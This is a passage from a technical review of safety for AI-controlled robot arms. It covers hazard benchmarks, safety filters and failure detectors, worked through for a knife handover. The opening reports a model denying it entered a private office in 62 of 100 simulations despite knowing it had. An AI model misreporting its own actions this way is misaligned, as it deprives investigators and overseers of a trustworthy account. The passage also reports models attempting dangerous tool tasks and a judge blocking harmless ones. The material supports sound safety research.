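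In 62 of 100 simulations of another scenario, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. Even if it entered because it misread its surroundings, the denial was dishonest. If a mechanic is cut during a handover, investigators should therefore rely on camera and force recordings, not on the model's account of which end of the knife it offered.

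Models also carry out dangerous requests when the words alone reveal the danger. In September, Robocurve tested models on real robot arms with instructions that included putting a screwdriver into a toaster, heating a compressed-air can, and mixing containers labelled bleach and ammonia. Tom's Hardware reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra attempted 158 of 160 trials, excluding a task to stab a baby doll. Fable refused the doll task all 20 times, while Astra never refused it on safety grounds. The doll task was the only one that named a violent act and the only one with a human-like target, so the results don't show which of the two made Fable refuse. If it was the wording, Fable might not refuse a polite request to bring a toddler a knife.

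Bhamidipaty and colleagues warn that their figures are not real-world rates, because they designed the experiments to bring out failures. The 30% is for one model in one scenario. Repeating that scenario many more times would probably give a rate between 22% and 40%, but this range does not measure how often a robot in an ordinary home would make the mistake. The comparison between the model's text answers and its actions when controlling the robot is more useful, because both tests used the same situations. It shows that a developer cannot approve a model for handing out tools by asking it questions about tools.

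Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford similarly argue in *Science Robotics* that efforts to align AI with human values fall dangerously short in robots, according to GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026).

### Familiar movements, dangerous objects

VLAs are less likely than general-purpose models to refuse, because they learn from demonstrations rather than from conversations about right and wrong. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a VLA notices when a movement it has learned becomes dangerous. They built pairs of simulated tasks that need the same movements but involve different objects. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on either a tray or a stovetop.

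The researchers trained four VLAs on 600 demonstrations of six safe tasks, then asked them to perform those tasks and their dangerous counterparts. They also recorded how far each attempt got. An attempt "commits" when the robot reaches the position just before the harm becomes irreversible, such as holding a fork at a socket. That way, a robot that drops the fork at the last moment isn't counted as having refused.

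The table gives the results for π0, the most capable of the four, in percent.

| Task | Safe version completed | Dangerous version completed | Dangerous version reached commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object into an outlet | 47 | 44 | 80 |
| Put an item into a drinking glass | 33 | 32 | 60 |
| Put an item into a dog's bowl | 36 | 29 | 72 |
| Pour a liquid | 24 | 18 | 42 |
| Drop an item into a bin | 28 | 25 | 45 |
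| Put an item into a microwave | 18 | 7 | 11 |

Averaged over the six tasks, π0 completed 31% of the safe versions and 26% of the dangerous ones, up from about 3% and 1% early in training. As the policy became more skilful, its completion rate rose almost as much on the dangerous versions as on the safe ones.

The microwave is the only task where π0 seems to hold back. It reached commitment in 35% of safe attempts but only 11% of dangerous ones. This is weak evidence of caution. The dangerous item was an egg, which was not in the safe demonstrations, so the robot may just have handled it badly. Another VLA reached commitment slightly more often in the dangerous version than in the safe one.

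Chen and colleagues conclude that VLAs can reproduce movements without the meaning of the scene constraining them. The evidence supports this for the policies tested, but their training made refusal unlikely because no demonstration showed a robot declining a request. The networks may still contain some knowledge of the danger that does not affect their movements. The benchmark's wider list of tasks includes moving a knife towards a crawling baby, but none of the six tasks in the table involves a knife.

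### A layer that can refuse

A separate program can stop the robot if the policy does not refuse an unsafe handover. Chen and colleagues built two versions of a Safety Option Layer, a filter that either passes on the policy's next movement or replaces it with a command to hold still. The filter works with an existing policy and needs no training.

One version uses written rules. Each object has labels such as "metal tool" or "live electrical", and each rule blocks a combination of held object, target and type of action. One rule stops a metal tool from being inserted into anything live. Others block liquids over electronics, pills or batteries in drinking glasses, items harmful to pets in food bowls, valuables in bins and pressurised food in microwaves. For handovers, a developer could add a rule against giving a sharp tool to a child.

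These rules intercepted every hazard in the tests without harming performance on the safe tasks. But the researchers point out that the setup guaranteed this result, since they wrote rules for these hazards and the simulator supplied the labels. A real robot has to get its labels from a camera and a network, and the rule about children works only if the labels "sharp tool" and "child" are correct. The Claude models may have gone wrong at this labeling step.

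The other version uses a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, as a judge. The judge receives the instruction, one camera image and a short description of the planned action, sometimes with the names of the objects. It returns a risk score from 0 to 1, a decision to allow or freeze, and a brief reason. In Chen and colleagues' examples, it assigned 1.0 to a metal utensil near a power strip and 0.9 to medication or a battery in a glass, and blocked these actions.

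It did much worse on other hazards. It never flagged throwing valuables such as a gold ring or an identity card into a bin, and it rated the risk in one of these cases at only 0.1. It also missed a substantial share of food contamination. It made the most false alarms on fire hazards, apparently because it treated visible flames as dangerous even in safe scenes. It also sometimes blocked harmless tasks when a baby was present. Such overcaution is probably worthwhile when the tool is an open knife.

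Even a judge that missed nothing would need time to answer. In Robocurve's tests, Fable took a median of 23 seconds to refuse. A gripper moving at 0.2 m/s would travel 4.6 m in that time, so a judge this slow should decide before the robot picks up the knife.

Holding still can also cause harm. When the layer blocks an action, it may also open the gripper so that the robot stops interacting with the object. This makes sense when a robot is about to put a fork into a socket, but if the robot were holding a knife over the mechanic, the knife would fall. A handover system would need a different response, such as keeping the gripper closed and returning the knife to the bench.

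### Limiting the speed of approach

A robot that chooses a suitable recipient can still cut that person with the blade. The Safety Option Layer allows or blocks whole actions, whereas AEGIS, presented in *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), adjusts movements while the robot works. AEGIS uses a control barrier function, a formula whose value is positive while the robot is in a safe state and zero at the edge of safety.

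Let h be the barrier function. The filter permits only movements that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive number called the gain. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If the robot always moves as fast as the rule allows, then

h(t) = h(0)e^(−γt)

which gets ever closer to zero but never becomes negative. A robot that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one.

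Suppose the robot must keep its gripper at least 0.10 m from a stationary hand. If d is the distance between them, then h = d − 0.10 m. A gripper 0.30 m from the hand has h = 0.20 m, so with a gain of 1 per second it may approach at no more than 0.20 m/s. The next table also shows the limits with a gain of 10 per second, the value Hu and colleagues used.

| Distance to the hand | h | Fastest approach, gain 1 | Fastest approach, gain 10 |
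|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 0.20 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.12 m | 0.02 m | 0.02 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A higher gain lets the robot work faster but makes it brake later. With a gain of 10, the filter would not slow an arm approaching at 0.2 m/s until the gripper was 2 cm from the limit. The calculation assumes that the arm can change speed immediately, which a heavy arm cannot do.

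If the policy's movement breaks the rule, the filter looks for the closest one that does not. In mathematical terms, it chooses the movement u that minimises

‖u − u(policy)‖²

subject to the barrier condition. For example, suppose the policy tells the gripper to move towards the hand at 0.5 m/s and sideways at 0.3 m/s when it is 0.30 m away. With a gain of 1, the filter reduces the approach to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways movement unchanged. If the original movement is already safe, the filter does nothing.

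AEGIS has to find the obstacle before it can apply the rule. A vision-language model, GLM-4.5V, uses the instruction and an image to identify the one object most likely to get in the arm's way. Another network locates this object in the image, and depth cameras in front of and behind the scene measure points on its surface. The software discards the points furthest from the centre, which may be measurement errors, and fits the smallest ellipsoid around the rest. It represents the gripper as another ellipsoid and calculates h from the gap between the two.

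### How often the robot still hit something

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, their version of the LIBERO tasks with added obstacles such as milk cartons, wine bottles and mugs. The benchmark has 32 scenarios with 50 attempts each. π0.5 avoided moving any obstacle in 18.7% of attempts on its own and in 77.9% with AEGIS.

The robot also completed more tasks: its success rate rose from 50.9% to 68.1%. Without the filter, it often knocked obstacles onto the object it was supposed to pick up, or blocked its own path with them. The calculation that adjusts the movement took about a third of a millisecond, so it hardly slowed the robot down.

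These are large improvements, but about 350 of the 1,600 attempts still involved a collision. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle, but the proof assumes that the software has chosen the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids enclose both the obstacle and the gripper. In practice, the vision-language model sometimes named the wrong object, the detector sometimes found the wrong region, and cleaning up the measured points could make the ellipsoid too small. The filter also did not protect the rest of the arm, which occasionally hit something.

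The filter's own records would not show such mistakes. In the runs that Hu and colleagues plotted, h never fell below zero, which confirms that the gripper stayed away from the ellipsoid, but part of the real object may have been outside it.

AEGIS's clean-up step could be especially harmful when the object is a hand. It discards the 20% of points furthest from the object's centre. On an outstretched hand, many of those points would be on the fingertips, the part a knife is most likely to cut.

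The benchmark's collision count would also miss many injuries. It registers a collision when an obstacle moves, but a blade can cut a finger without moving it.

Sometimes the robot avoided the obstacle but then failed its task, because the filter had pushed the arm into positions that were rare or absent in π0.5's training data. The policy became unreliable there, as it did in other changed scenes. If this happened during a handover, an unreliable policy would be controlling an arm that still held the knife.

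### When the obstacle is also the destination

If AEGIS treated the mechanic's hand as an obstacle, it would prevent the handover. With the limit from the example, the gripper would stop 10 cm from the hand. The mechanic could try to reach the rest of the way, but h also falls as the hand approaches the gripper. If the hand approached at 0.5 m/s, a filter that accounted for the hand's motion would make the gripper retreat at 0.5 m/s once it was at the limit, so the mechanic would get no closer to the knife.

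The published version would not retreat, because it locates the obstacle before the movement begins and then treats it as stationary. Hu and colleagues leave fast-moving obstacles to later work. This limitation is worse for a handover, because if the person's hand moved, the filter would still keep the robot away from where the hand had been.

Switching the filter off for the last few centimetres would allow the handover but remove the protection when the blade is closest to the hand. A better approach is to constrain the blade and let the handle touch the person. The barrier function then becomes

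h = (shortest distance between the blade and the hand) − m

where m is the required margin. The handle has no minimum distance, while the gripper could have a separate speed or force limit.

The margin would have to be small. Suppose the knife's handle is 12 cm long and the mechanic's grip covers 9 cm of it. Even if the mechanic holds the far end, the nearest finger is 3 cm from the blade. With a margin of 2 cm, the combined error in locating the hand and the blade can be no more than 1 cm. AEGIS updates its movements 20 times a second, and a hand moving at 1 m/s covers 5 cm between updates. The most difficult moment is just before the grasp, because the hand and the knife move together once the mechanic holds the handle.

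Rotation matters more for a blade than for a gripper. If the wrist turns at 1 radian per second (about 57 degrees per second), a knife tip 15 cm from the axis moves at 0.15 m/s even though the gripper stays where it is. Hu and colleagues prevented the gripper from rotating, so their results do not show whether the filter can control this motion. Their gripper ellipsoid also has a fixed size, so an engineer would need to add a separate shape for the knife.

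When a filter has several constraints, they may conflict. AEGIS has only one, for one obstacle, which makes the closest safe movement easy to find. Under the car, the filter would have to keep the blade away from the mechanic's hand, forearm and face while keeping the robot's arm off the bodywork. If the mechanic reached up quickly, there might be no movement that satisfied all the constraints. The filter would need to rank them, presumably putting the mechanic's safety above avoiding damage to the car.

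Constraining the blade is probably the right design for an open knife. But like a speed limit, it cannot control a pull from the mechanic, and it has no effect after the release.

### If the filter sees the wrong thing

A filter that constrains the blade can make a recognition error worse. Suppose the software confuses the two ends of the knife, as LLM-Handover sometimes did with a screwdriver's shaft and handle. The filter would then keep the handle away from the mechanic's hand and allow the blade to touch it, while its calculations showed that the handover was safe.

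The Safety Option Layer has a similar weakness. If its judge mistakes a toddler for a crouching adult, it may approve handing over the knife. Adding a judge helps most when it makes different mistakes from the policy. If each misreads 10% of scenes and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of scenes. If the same poor lighting confuses both, the figure could be close to 10%. Separate cameras and different kinds of sensors would make shared errors less likely, but developers would still have to measure how often both misread the same scene.

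Slowing down cannot correct this kind of error either. A filter based only on distance would let the robot present the handle to a toddler, slowly and at the correct angle, because its formula does not include who the recipient is. A handover robot therefore needs to check the recipient and limit the blade's movement.

A garage could reduce how much the robot has to recognise. It could let the robot hand over knives only at a bench in a locked, staff-only area, so that keeping toddlers away from them does not depend on the robot's cameras. The robot could also take tools from labelled slots that each fit only one type, so that the slot would identify the tool and its orientation. A filter would still need a sensor that can locate the mechanic's fingers in the last few centimetres, where the gripper and the knife may block the camera's view.

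## SAFE: predicting failure from the model's internal features

A safety filter prevents only the dangers that its designers described in advance. If a knife starts to slip, the gripper may still be within the permitted limits on speed and distance. A failure detector could help. This program monitors a policy and raises an alarm when the current attempt is likely to fail, so that the robot can stop or ask for help.

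*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) presents a failure detector for VLAs. Most earlier detectors were each trained on a single task, which doesn't suit a policy that people can ask to do almost anything. The researchers trained SAFE on several tasks at once and also tested it on tasks outside the training set.

### What the features contain

When a VLA turns an image and an instruction into a movement, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers, called internal features. Zollo and Zemel used only the model's final output probabilities, which predicted failure poorly. The features contain much more information about how the model represents the scene.

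Gu and colleagues recorded the features of π0-FAST, a version of π0 that builds its movements from a fixed set of symbols, during ten long LIBERO tasks. They plotted the features with t-SNE, which draws each set of features as a point on a flat map and places similar sets close together. The points from failing attempts gathered in one region, whatever the task, even though t-SNE wasn't given any information about which attempts failed. In one attempt, the points stayed outside this "failure zone" until the robot dropped a pot, and then moved into it.

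The researchers conclude that VLAs have general knowledge of success and failure, but part of the pattern may have a simpler cause. When π0-FAST failed in these tests, it mostly moved erratically and took the arm out of the camera's view, so the images looked alike. OpenVLA tended to freeze, and its failures formed several small clusters. On a real robot with more varied tasks, the map showed no clear separation. A trained detector can still find differences that don't appear on a flat map, but these results make a universal failure zone less likely.

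### From features to a failure score

SAFE takes features from the model's last layer, just before the model converts them into a movement. This layer produces several lists of features for each action chunk. The researchers tried different ways of combining these into a single list, e, such as averaging them or keeping only the last, and chose the one that worked best on known tasks.

A small network then turns e into a failure score. One version, SAFE-MLP, rates each moment separately between 0 and 1 and adds up the ratings:

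s(t) = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

Here g is a two-layer network, and σ maps its output to a value between 0 and 1. If the first four ratings are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, the score rises from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2. It never falls, even if the robot recovers. The other version, SAFE-LSTM, uses a network with a memory of earlier moments. Its score stays between 0 and 1 and can fall.

Both versions learn from recorded rollouts labelled y = 1 for failure and y = 0 for success. SAFE-MLP minimises

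Loss = Σᵢ [yᵢ Σₜ (t − sᵢ(t)) + (1 − yᵢ) Σₜ sᵢ(t)]

where i numbers the rollouts. Since the score at step t cannot exceed t, training pushes the scores of failed rollouts up towards this maximum and those of successful rollouts down towards zero. SAFE-LSTM uses cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no predictions:

Loss = −Σᵢ Σₜ [yᵢ log sᵢ(t) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − sᵢ(t))]

One label covers the whole rollout, so nobody has to mark the moment when things went wrong. But this also trains the network to treat the first seconds of a failed rollout as a failure, even if the robot was still doing well.

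Calculating a score takes less than a millisecond, but new features arrive only when the policy computes a new action chunk. In the chair task, this happened every 0.8 seconds, and a gripper moving at 0.2 m/s travels 16 cm in that time.

### Setting the alarm threshold

SAFE sets its alarm threshold with conformal prediction, which uses past runs to limit the rate of one kind of error, provided new runs resemble the old ones. SAFE uses it to limit false alarms, which are alarms during runs that would have succeeded.

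The simplest version uses a fixed threshold. Suppose the developers have 19 successful calibration runs and tolerate false alarms in 10% of successful runs. They note the highest score in each run and sort these 19 peaks from smallest to largest. The threshold is the k-th smallest peak, according to a rule given by Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*:

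k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18

Here n is the number of calibration runs, α is the tolerated false-alarm rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the 18th smallest peak is 0.62, the detector raises an alarm whenever the score goes above 0.62.

This works because, if a new successful run resembles the 19 old ones, its peak score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. That probability is the same even if the network's scores don't help predict failure.

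The 10% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the developers might have recorded. With any one set, the true rate may be higher or lower, and there is about an 8% chance that it exceeds 20%. A small set also limits how low a false-alarm rate the developers can choose. For a rate of 1%, the formula sets the threshold at the 20th smallest peak, but there are only 19. The threshold is then infinite, and the detector never raises an alarm. The developers would need at least 99 successful runs to avoid this.

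The guarantee does not cover failures, so a detector that never raises an alarm still satisfies it. An α of 10% also does not mean that an alarm is 90% likely to be right, although Gu and colleagues describe declaring a failure with "nominal confidence" 1 − α. Suppose 50 of 1,000 handovers fail, and the detector catches 40 of them but also raises false alarms in 95 of the 950 successes. Then only 40 of its 135 alarms, or about 30%, are correct.

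A fixed threshold suits SAFE-MLP badly because its score accumulates. A threshold high enough for the end of a task would miss trouble at the beginning. SAFE therefore uses a threshold that changes over time:

threshold(t) = μ(t) + h(t)

Here μ(t) is the average score of successful calibration runs at time t, and h(t) is a margin that is wider when successful runs differ more from one another. To set the margin, the software measures how far each calibration run rises above the average and ranks these deviations, much as the simple version ranks peaks. Under the same assumption, a new successful run has a probability of about 1 − α of staying below the threshold throughout, so the limit on false alarms applies to the whole attempt, even though the detector checks the score many times.

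### How accurate the scores were

Gu and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0 on ten LIBERO tasks, with 50 rollouts per task. They also tested a reproduction of π0 on eight tasks in SimplerEnv, another simulator. On a real arm, they ran π0-FAST on 13 tabletop tasks and collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each. One task was to put a knife on a plate, but none was a handover. In every experiment, they kept some tasks out of the training data, including three of the 13 on the real arm.

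LIBERO ends a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed rollouts last longest, and a detector could get a perfect result just by measuring time. To rule out this shortcut, the researchers compared scores at the same time limit for all rollouts of a task.

The main measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout has a higher peak score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%. The table compares SAFE-MLP with a simpler method that checks whether the current features are closer to stored features from successes or from failures.

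| Experiment | SAFE-MLP, seen tasks | SAFE-MLP, unseen tasks | Stored features, seen tasks | Stored features, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 72.7% | 73.5% | 67.1% | 69.5% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 90.1% | 80.4% | 92.1% | 84.6% |
| π0, LIBERO | 73.5% | 73.3% | 75.8% | 70.3% |
| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | 89.5% | 84.8% | 90.2% | 71.3% |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 86.8% | 64.2% | 80.2% | 59.5% |

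On unseen tasks, SAFE-MLP averaged 78% across the simulations and SAFE-LSTM 77%, compared with 74% for the stored features. Methods based on the model's output probabilities scored 54% to 62%, which fits Zollo and Zemel's results. Some methods that sample ten possible movements and measure how much they differ did slightly better than SAFE in individual experiments, but the sampling made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

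The real-arm result matters most for handovers, and accuracy there dropped by more than 20 points on unseen tasks. The best alternative scored 60.3%, and results varied by about five points depending on which tasks the researchers held back, so SAFE's lead is uncertain. In three of the five experiments, false alarms on successful rollouts of unseen tasks also exceeded the chosen rate. The researchers attribute this to differences between the calibration tasks and the new ones.

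### Whether the alarms came early enough

People watched recordings of failed rollouts and marked when they would have intervened. In simulation, SAFE-MLP often raised its alarm before that point. With π0-FAST on LIBERO, it predicted 40% of the failures after the first step.

The arm has hardly moved at that point, so the detector is probably recognising scenes in which the policy tends to fail. That would be useful in a handover, because the robot might not yet have picked up the knife. But some of the rollouts failed only because they were too slow. Annotators marked the failure at the end of those rollouts, so almost any alarm counted as early. In two examples from the real arm, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper, which is too late if the object is a knife.

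Podolinsky and colleagues measured timing more strictly, by calculating the share of failures that a detector caught at or before the moment of failure, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. By this measure, a detector that guessed at the start of each rollout would score 20%. On a real arm, SAFE-LSTM scored 44.5% on seen tasks but only 25.1% on unseen ones. The researchers' own detector, VLA-TuG, scored only slightly higher, with 47.6% and 25.8%.

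VLA-TuG had a clearer lead in simulation. When the task required a skill missing from the training data, it scored 39.0%, compared with 30.1% for SAFE-LSTM. VLA-TuG learns only from the part of a failed rollout before the failure, not from what the scene looks like afterwards. When the researchers trained the same network with SAFE's labels, it scored only 21.6%. The failure times are approximate because a language model marked them from video, but moving them one or two seconds later did not change the ranking in these simulations.

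The same study applied SAFE's time-varying threshold to VLA-TuG's scores. The table gives average results from 14 simulated splits of the tasks.

| Tolerated false alarms | False alarms, seen tasks | False alarms, unseen tasks | Failures caught in time, seen tasks | Failures caught in time, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% | 14.9% | 33.9% | 26.3% |
| 30% | 27.8% | 54.1% | 71.2% | 67.3% |
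| 50% | 49.0% | 83.1% | 90.6% | 87.2% |

In the last row, the robot would interrupt 83% of the successful runs on unseen tasks and still miss about one failure in eight.

Podolinsky and colleagues therefore propose a calibration method that limits both false alarms and missed failures. It needs recorded failures as well as successes, and it gives no threshold if the detector cannot meet both targets. With a tolerated false-alarm rate of 20%, it could guarantee catching at least 35% of failures in time in only seven of the 14 splits. This is less misleading than a guarantee about false alarms alone, but a guaranteed 35% is far too low for a knife handover.

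### Changed scenes

SAFE also becomes less accurate when familiar tasks are done in changed scenes. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a real arm with clutter, new objects, different lighting and other changes. With π0, SAFE's F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct, averaged 0.41 across a range of thresholds. A rule that declared every rollout a failure would have scored 0.73, since most rollouts failed. Such a rule is useless in practice, but the comparison suggests SAFE missed many failures.

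The researchers then added rollouts with extra objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data. This raised the score to 0.54 with π0 and from 0.75 to 0.81 with π0-FAST. They acknowledge that adding this data does not restore the formal guarantee in new conditions.

Zhu and colleagues retrained SAFE-MLP on their 1,400 simulated rollouts in changed scenes. Its ROC-AUC rose from 73% after 30 movements to 81% after 60. Their own detector, which also uses the movements themselves, rose from 77% to 85%. But by the 60th movement, its score had crossed the alarm threshold at least once in 51% of the successful rollouts, so a robot that stopped at the first alarm would have interrupted all of these.

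### Recording failures near people

The tests on the real arm used 390 recorded failures. If a policy fails in one of every 100 knife handovers, recording 30 failures would take about 3,000 handovers, and each failure would happen near a person's hand. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* warns that collecting failures can be unsafe, and that the recordings may not cover what goes wrong in new conditions.

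Blunt knives would also reduce the danger of collecting failures, and simulation could supply many of them. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a detector in simulation and calibrated it on real rollouts. It scored 0.52, compared with 0.48 for a detector that used only the smaller set of real recordings. Detectors trained on successes alone don't need recorded failures.

The recordings would also need different labels. SAFE learns only whether the robot completed its task, so a slow but harmless handover might count as a failure. To predict injuries, developers would have to label each handover by how close the tool's edge came to the person's skin.

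### Shared blind spots and unfamiliar people

SAFE depends on the features of the model it checks. If the VLA mistakes the blade for the handle, its features may look like those of an ordinary handover, and the failure score may stay low.

One of Gu and colleagues' examples partly answers this objection. OpenVLA missed an object and carried on as if it were holding it, but SAFE still raised an alarm. So a model's features can contain signs of failure even when its movements don't reflect them. However, an empty gripper is easy to see, and missed grasps are common enough to appear often in training. If the model confuses the blade with the handle, its features may contain no such signs. The VLA and the detector also use the same cameras, so one broken camera could disable both.

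The tests on unseen tasks do not show how well SAFE would work with unfamiliar people either. On the real arm, a new task meant a different instruction and often a different object, but nobody reached for what the robot was holding. A mechanic taking a tool may hesitate, reach early or change grip in response to the robot.

Calibration would have to cover these differences. Developers would learn little about other people from 19 handovers to the same patient colleague. They could instead record one successful handover with each of 19 mechanics chosen at random from a garage. The 10% limit, which covers only needless stops, could then apply to a first handover with another randomly chosen mechanic from that garage, provided the tools and the scene stayed similar.

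## Failure detectors that need no recorded failures

SAFE learns partly from recorded failures, and in a knife handover each failure would have to happen near someone's hand. Developers can avoid this by training a detector only on successful attempts and having it raise an alarm when a new attempt looks different.

### Plans that contradict each other

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sentinel, an early detector of this kind, for diffusion policies. Sentinel checks whether a policy keeps to its plan. A robot often executes only the first part of each action chunk, so the end of the old chunk covers the same moments as the start of the new one. If the old chunk passes an obstacle on the left and the new one passes it on the right, the arm may hit the obstacle.

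Sentinel's first component, STAC, samples many chunks at each step and measures how much they differ from the previous step's chunks where the two sets overlap in time. It adds up these differences during the attempt and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold that 95% of successful calibration runs stayed below.

A policy can also fail while following a steady plan, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. Sentinel detects such failures with a vision-language model, which receives a video of the attempt so far and judges whether the robot is making progress. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which includes a chapter on Sentinel, calls this use of separate detectors a divide-and-conquer strategy. In simulations where most failures were of this kind, STAC alone caught 44% of them, and STAC and the vision-language model together caught 93%.

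The researchers also tested Sentinel on 20 attempts by a real robot to push a chair into position. It caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm. With only ten failures, the true detection rate could be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. The alarms came 9.6 seconds into the attempt on average, and the vision-language model, GPT-4o, took an average of 14 seconds to answer. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that Sentinel detects failures as they happen and does not aim to predict them. That may be early enough when a robot is pushing a chair, but not when it is handing someone a blade.

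### Unfamiliar scenes and scattered actions

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tried to warn of failures earlier. Their detector, FIPER, raises an alarm only if it finds both an unfamiliar scene and uncertain actions.

It recognises unfamiliar scenes by random network distillation. The policy condenses its camera images into a list of numbers, e. A network g with random, fixed weights turns e into another list, and a second network f learns to reproduce g's output in scenes from successful attempts. The unfamiliarity score is

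s = ‖f(e) − g(e)‖

The output of g has no meaning of its own, but f was trained to match it only in familiar scenes. In other scenes f usually matches it poorly, which makes the score s large. If the receivers in the successful attempts all had bare hands, a gloved hand would probably raise s.

To measure uncertainty about actions, FIPER has the policy generate many chunks from the same images. It sorts the gripper positions in them into bins and calculates the entropy

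E = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k)

where p(k) is the share of samples in bin k. Suppose that four of eight samples pass 10 cm to the left of a mug and four pass 10 cm to the right. They fill two bins, and the entropy is 1 bit. If the eight samples instead fall into eight neighbouring bins, each 1 cm wide, the entropy is 3 bits, even though the positions are much closer together. In the first case the policy has two clear plans, and in the second it has none. Variance would rank the two cases the other way round, at about 100 and 5 cm².

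FIPER adds up each score over its most recent readings, so one odd image rarely causes an alarm. The researchers tested it on three simulated tasks, in which robots sorted blocks, stacked blocks and pushed a T-shaped object, and on two real ones, in which an arm folded a rope into a pretzel and a mobile robot pushed a chair. FIPER caught 91% of failures but also raised false alarms in 35% of successful attempts. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it left alone, was 78%, compared with 68% for STAC on the same tests. On average, FIPER's alarms came after 30% of the allowed time and STAC's after 42%. The comparison left out Sentinel's vision-language model, so it doesn't show that FIPER beats the full Sentinel system.

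These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose each method's settings by its results on these same tasks. FIPER's best results also used a type of threshold for which conformal prediction does not guarantee a limit on false alarms. With a threshold that has this guarantee, FIPER interrupted only 16% of successes, but it caught 72% of failures and took 47% of the allowed time to do so.

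FIPER can also raise an alarm when either score is high. With a fixed threshold, this version caught 93% of failures after 20% of the allowed time, but interrupted 57% of successful attempts. Römer and colleagues suggest this version for situations where a failure could endanger people, such as handing over an open knife.

### Checks that a VLA has time for

FIPER's tests used fairly small policies, each trained on a single task. With a VLA, generating many chunks at every step takes too long. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, tested action entropy and STAC on VLAs with 32 samples per step, but only on recordings, because both methods were too slow to run live on the robot. Their own detector, VLA-FAIL, uses only the one chunk that the VLA generates anyway to execute. It computes two scores and raises an alarm if either is too high.

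One score is the Mahalanobis distance between the model's current internal features and those it had on its training recordings:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the list of features in the last layer, μ is their average over the training recordings, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and which ones rise and fall together. Suppose there are two features, each with an average of 5 and a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The points (6, 6) and (6, 4) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, but D² is 1.1 for the first and 10 for the second. The second is larger because the features normally rise together, and at that point one is above its average while the other is below.

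VLA-FAIL calculates D² separately for each future movement in the chunk and uses the largest value. The method requires the recordings used for the VLA's final training and about an hour of preparation.

The other score, action chunk consistency (ACC), compares the old chunk with the new one, as STAC does, but uses only one sample of each. It divides the average difference between the planned gripper positions by the range of movement in the new plan. A 3 cm difference gives a score of 0.75 if the gripper is about to move 4 cm, but a score of 3 if it is about to move only 1 cm. The same difference matters more in a slow, precise movement, such as bringing a knife's handle to someone's palm.

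ACC works well when a failing robot moves jerkily. The Mahalanobis distance tends to work better when the robot keeps retrying an action or falls back on a default movement that doesn't suit the scene.

The researchers tested both on a real arm with two VLAs, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA. The six tasks included stacking blocks, putting cubes in a drawer and moving a toy carrot from a pan to a pot. The table shows the averages over these tasks for π0.5. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over different alarm thresholds. Delay is the fraction of the attempt that passes before the alarm, averaged in a similar way. A missed failure counts as a delay of 1.

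| Detector | Precision | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Action entropy, as in FIPER | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| STAC | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| ACC alone | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| VLA-FAIL (both) | 0.77 | 0.31 |

Seligmann and colleagues argue that only the combination of ACC and the Mahalanobis distance works well on nearly all tasks. For π0.5, however, ACC alone was more precise and just as fast. With X-VLA, the combination had a precision of 0.94, compared with 0.91 for action entropy and 0.48 for STAC. In about 9,600 simulated attempts on LIBERO-Plus, action entropy did about as well as VLA-FAIL for π0.5. VLA-FAIL's main advantage is therefore its speed. It lengthened each π0.5 computation from 77 to 78 milliseconds and each X-VLA computation from 136 to 139.

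A robot in use needs one particular threshold, and VLA-FAIL's results were less consistent when tested with one. With thresholds set from 20 successful attempts, it caught 89% of π0.5's failures in the toy kitchen but only 33% in a task with a toy mixer. The researchers point out that with so few attempts, a single unusual one can raise the threshold.

### Small changes to the model's weights

The perturbation method tests how firmly the training data determined the policy's actions. Curves that fit the same measurements tend to be close together near those measurements and diverge elsewhere. Similarly, slightly different versions of a VLA should produce similar actions in situations that training covered well and different actions in others.

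In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har create these versions without any retraining. They replace some of the model's weight matrices W with

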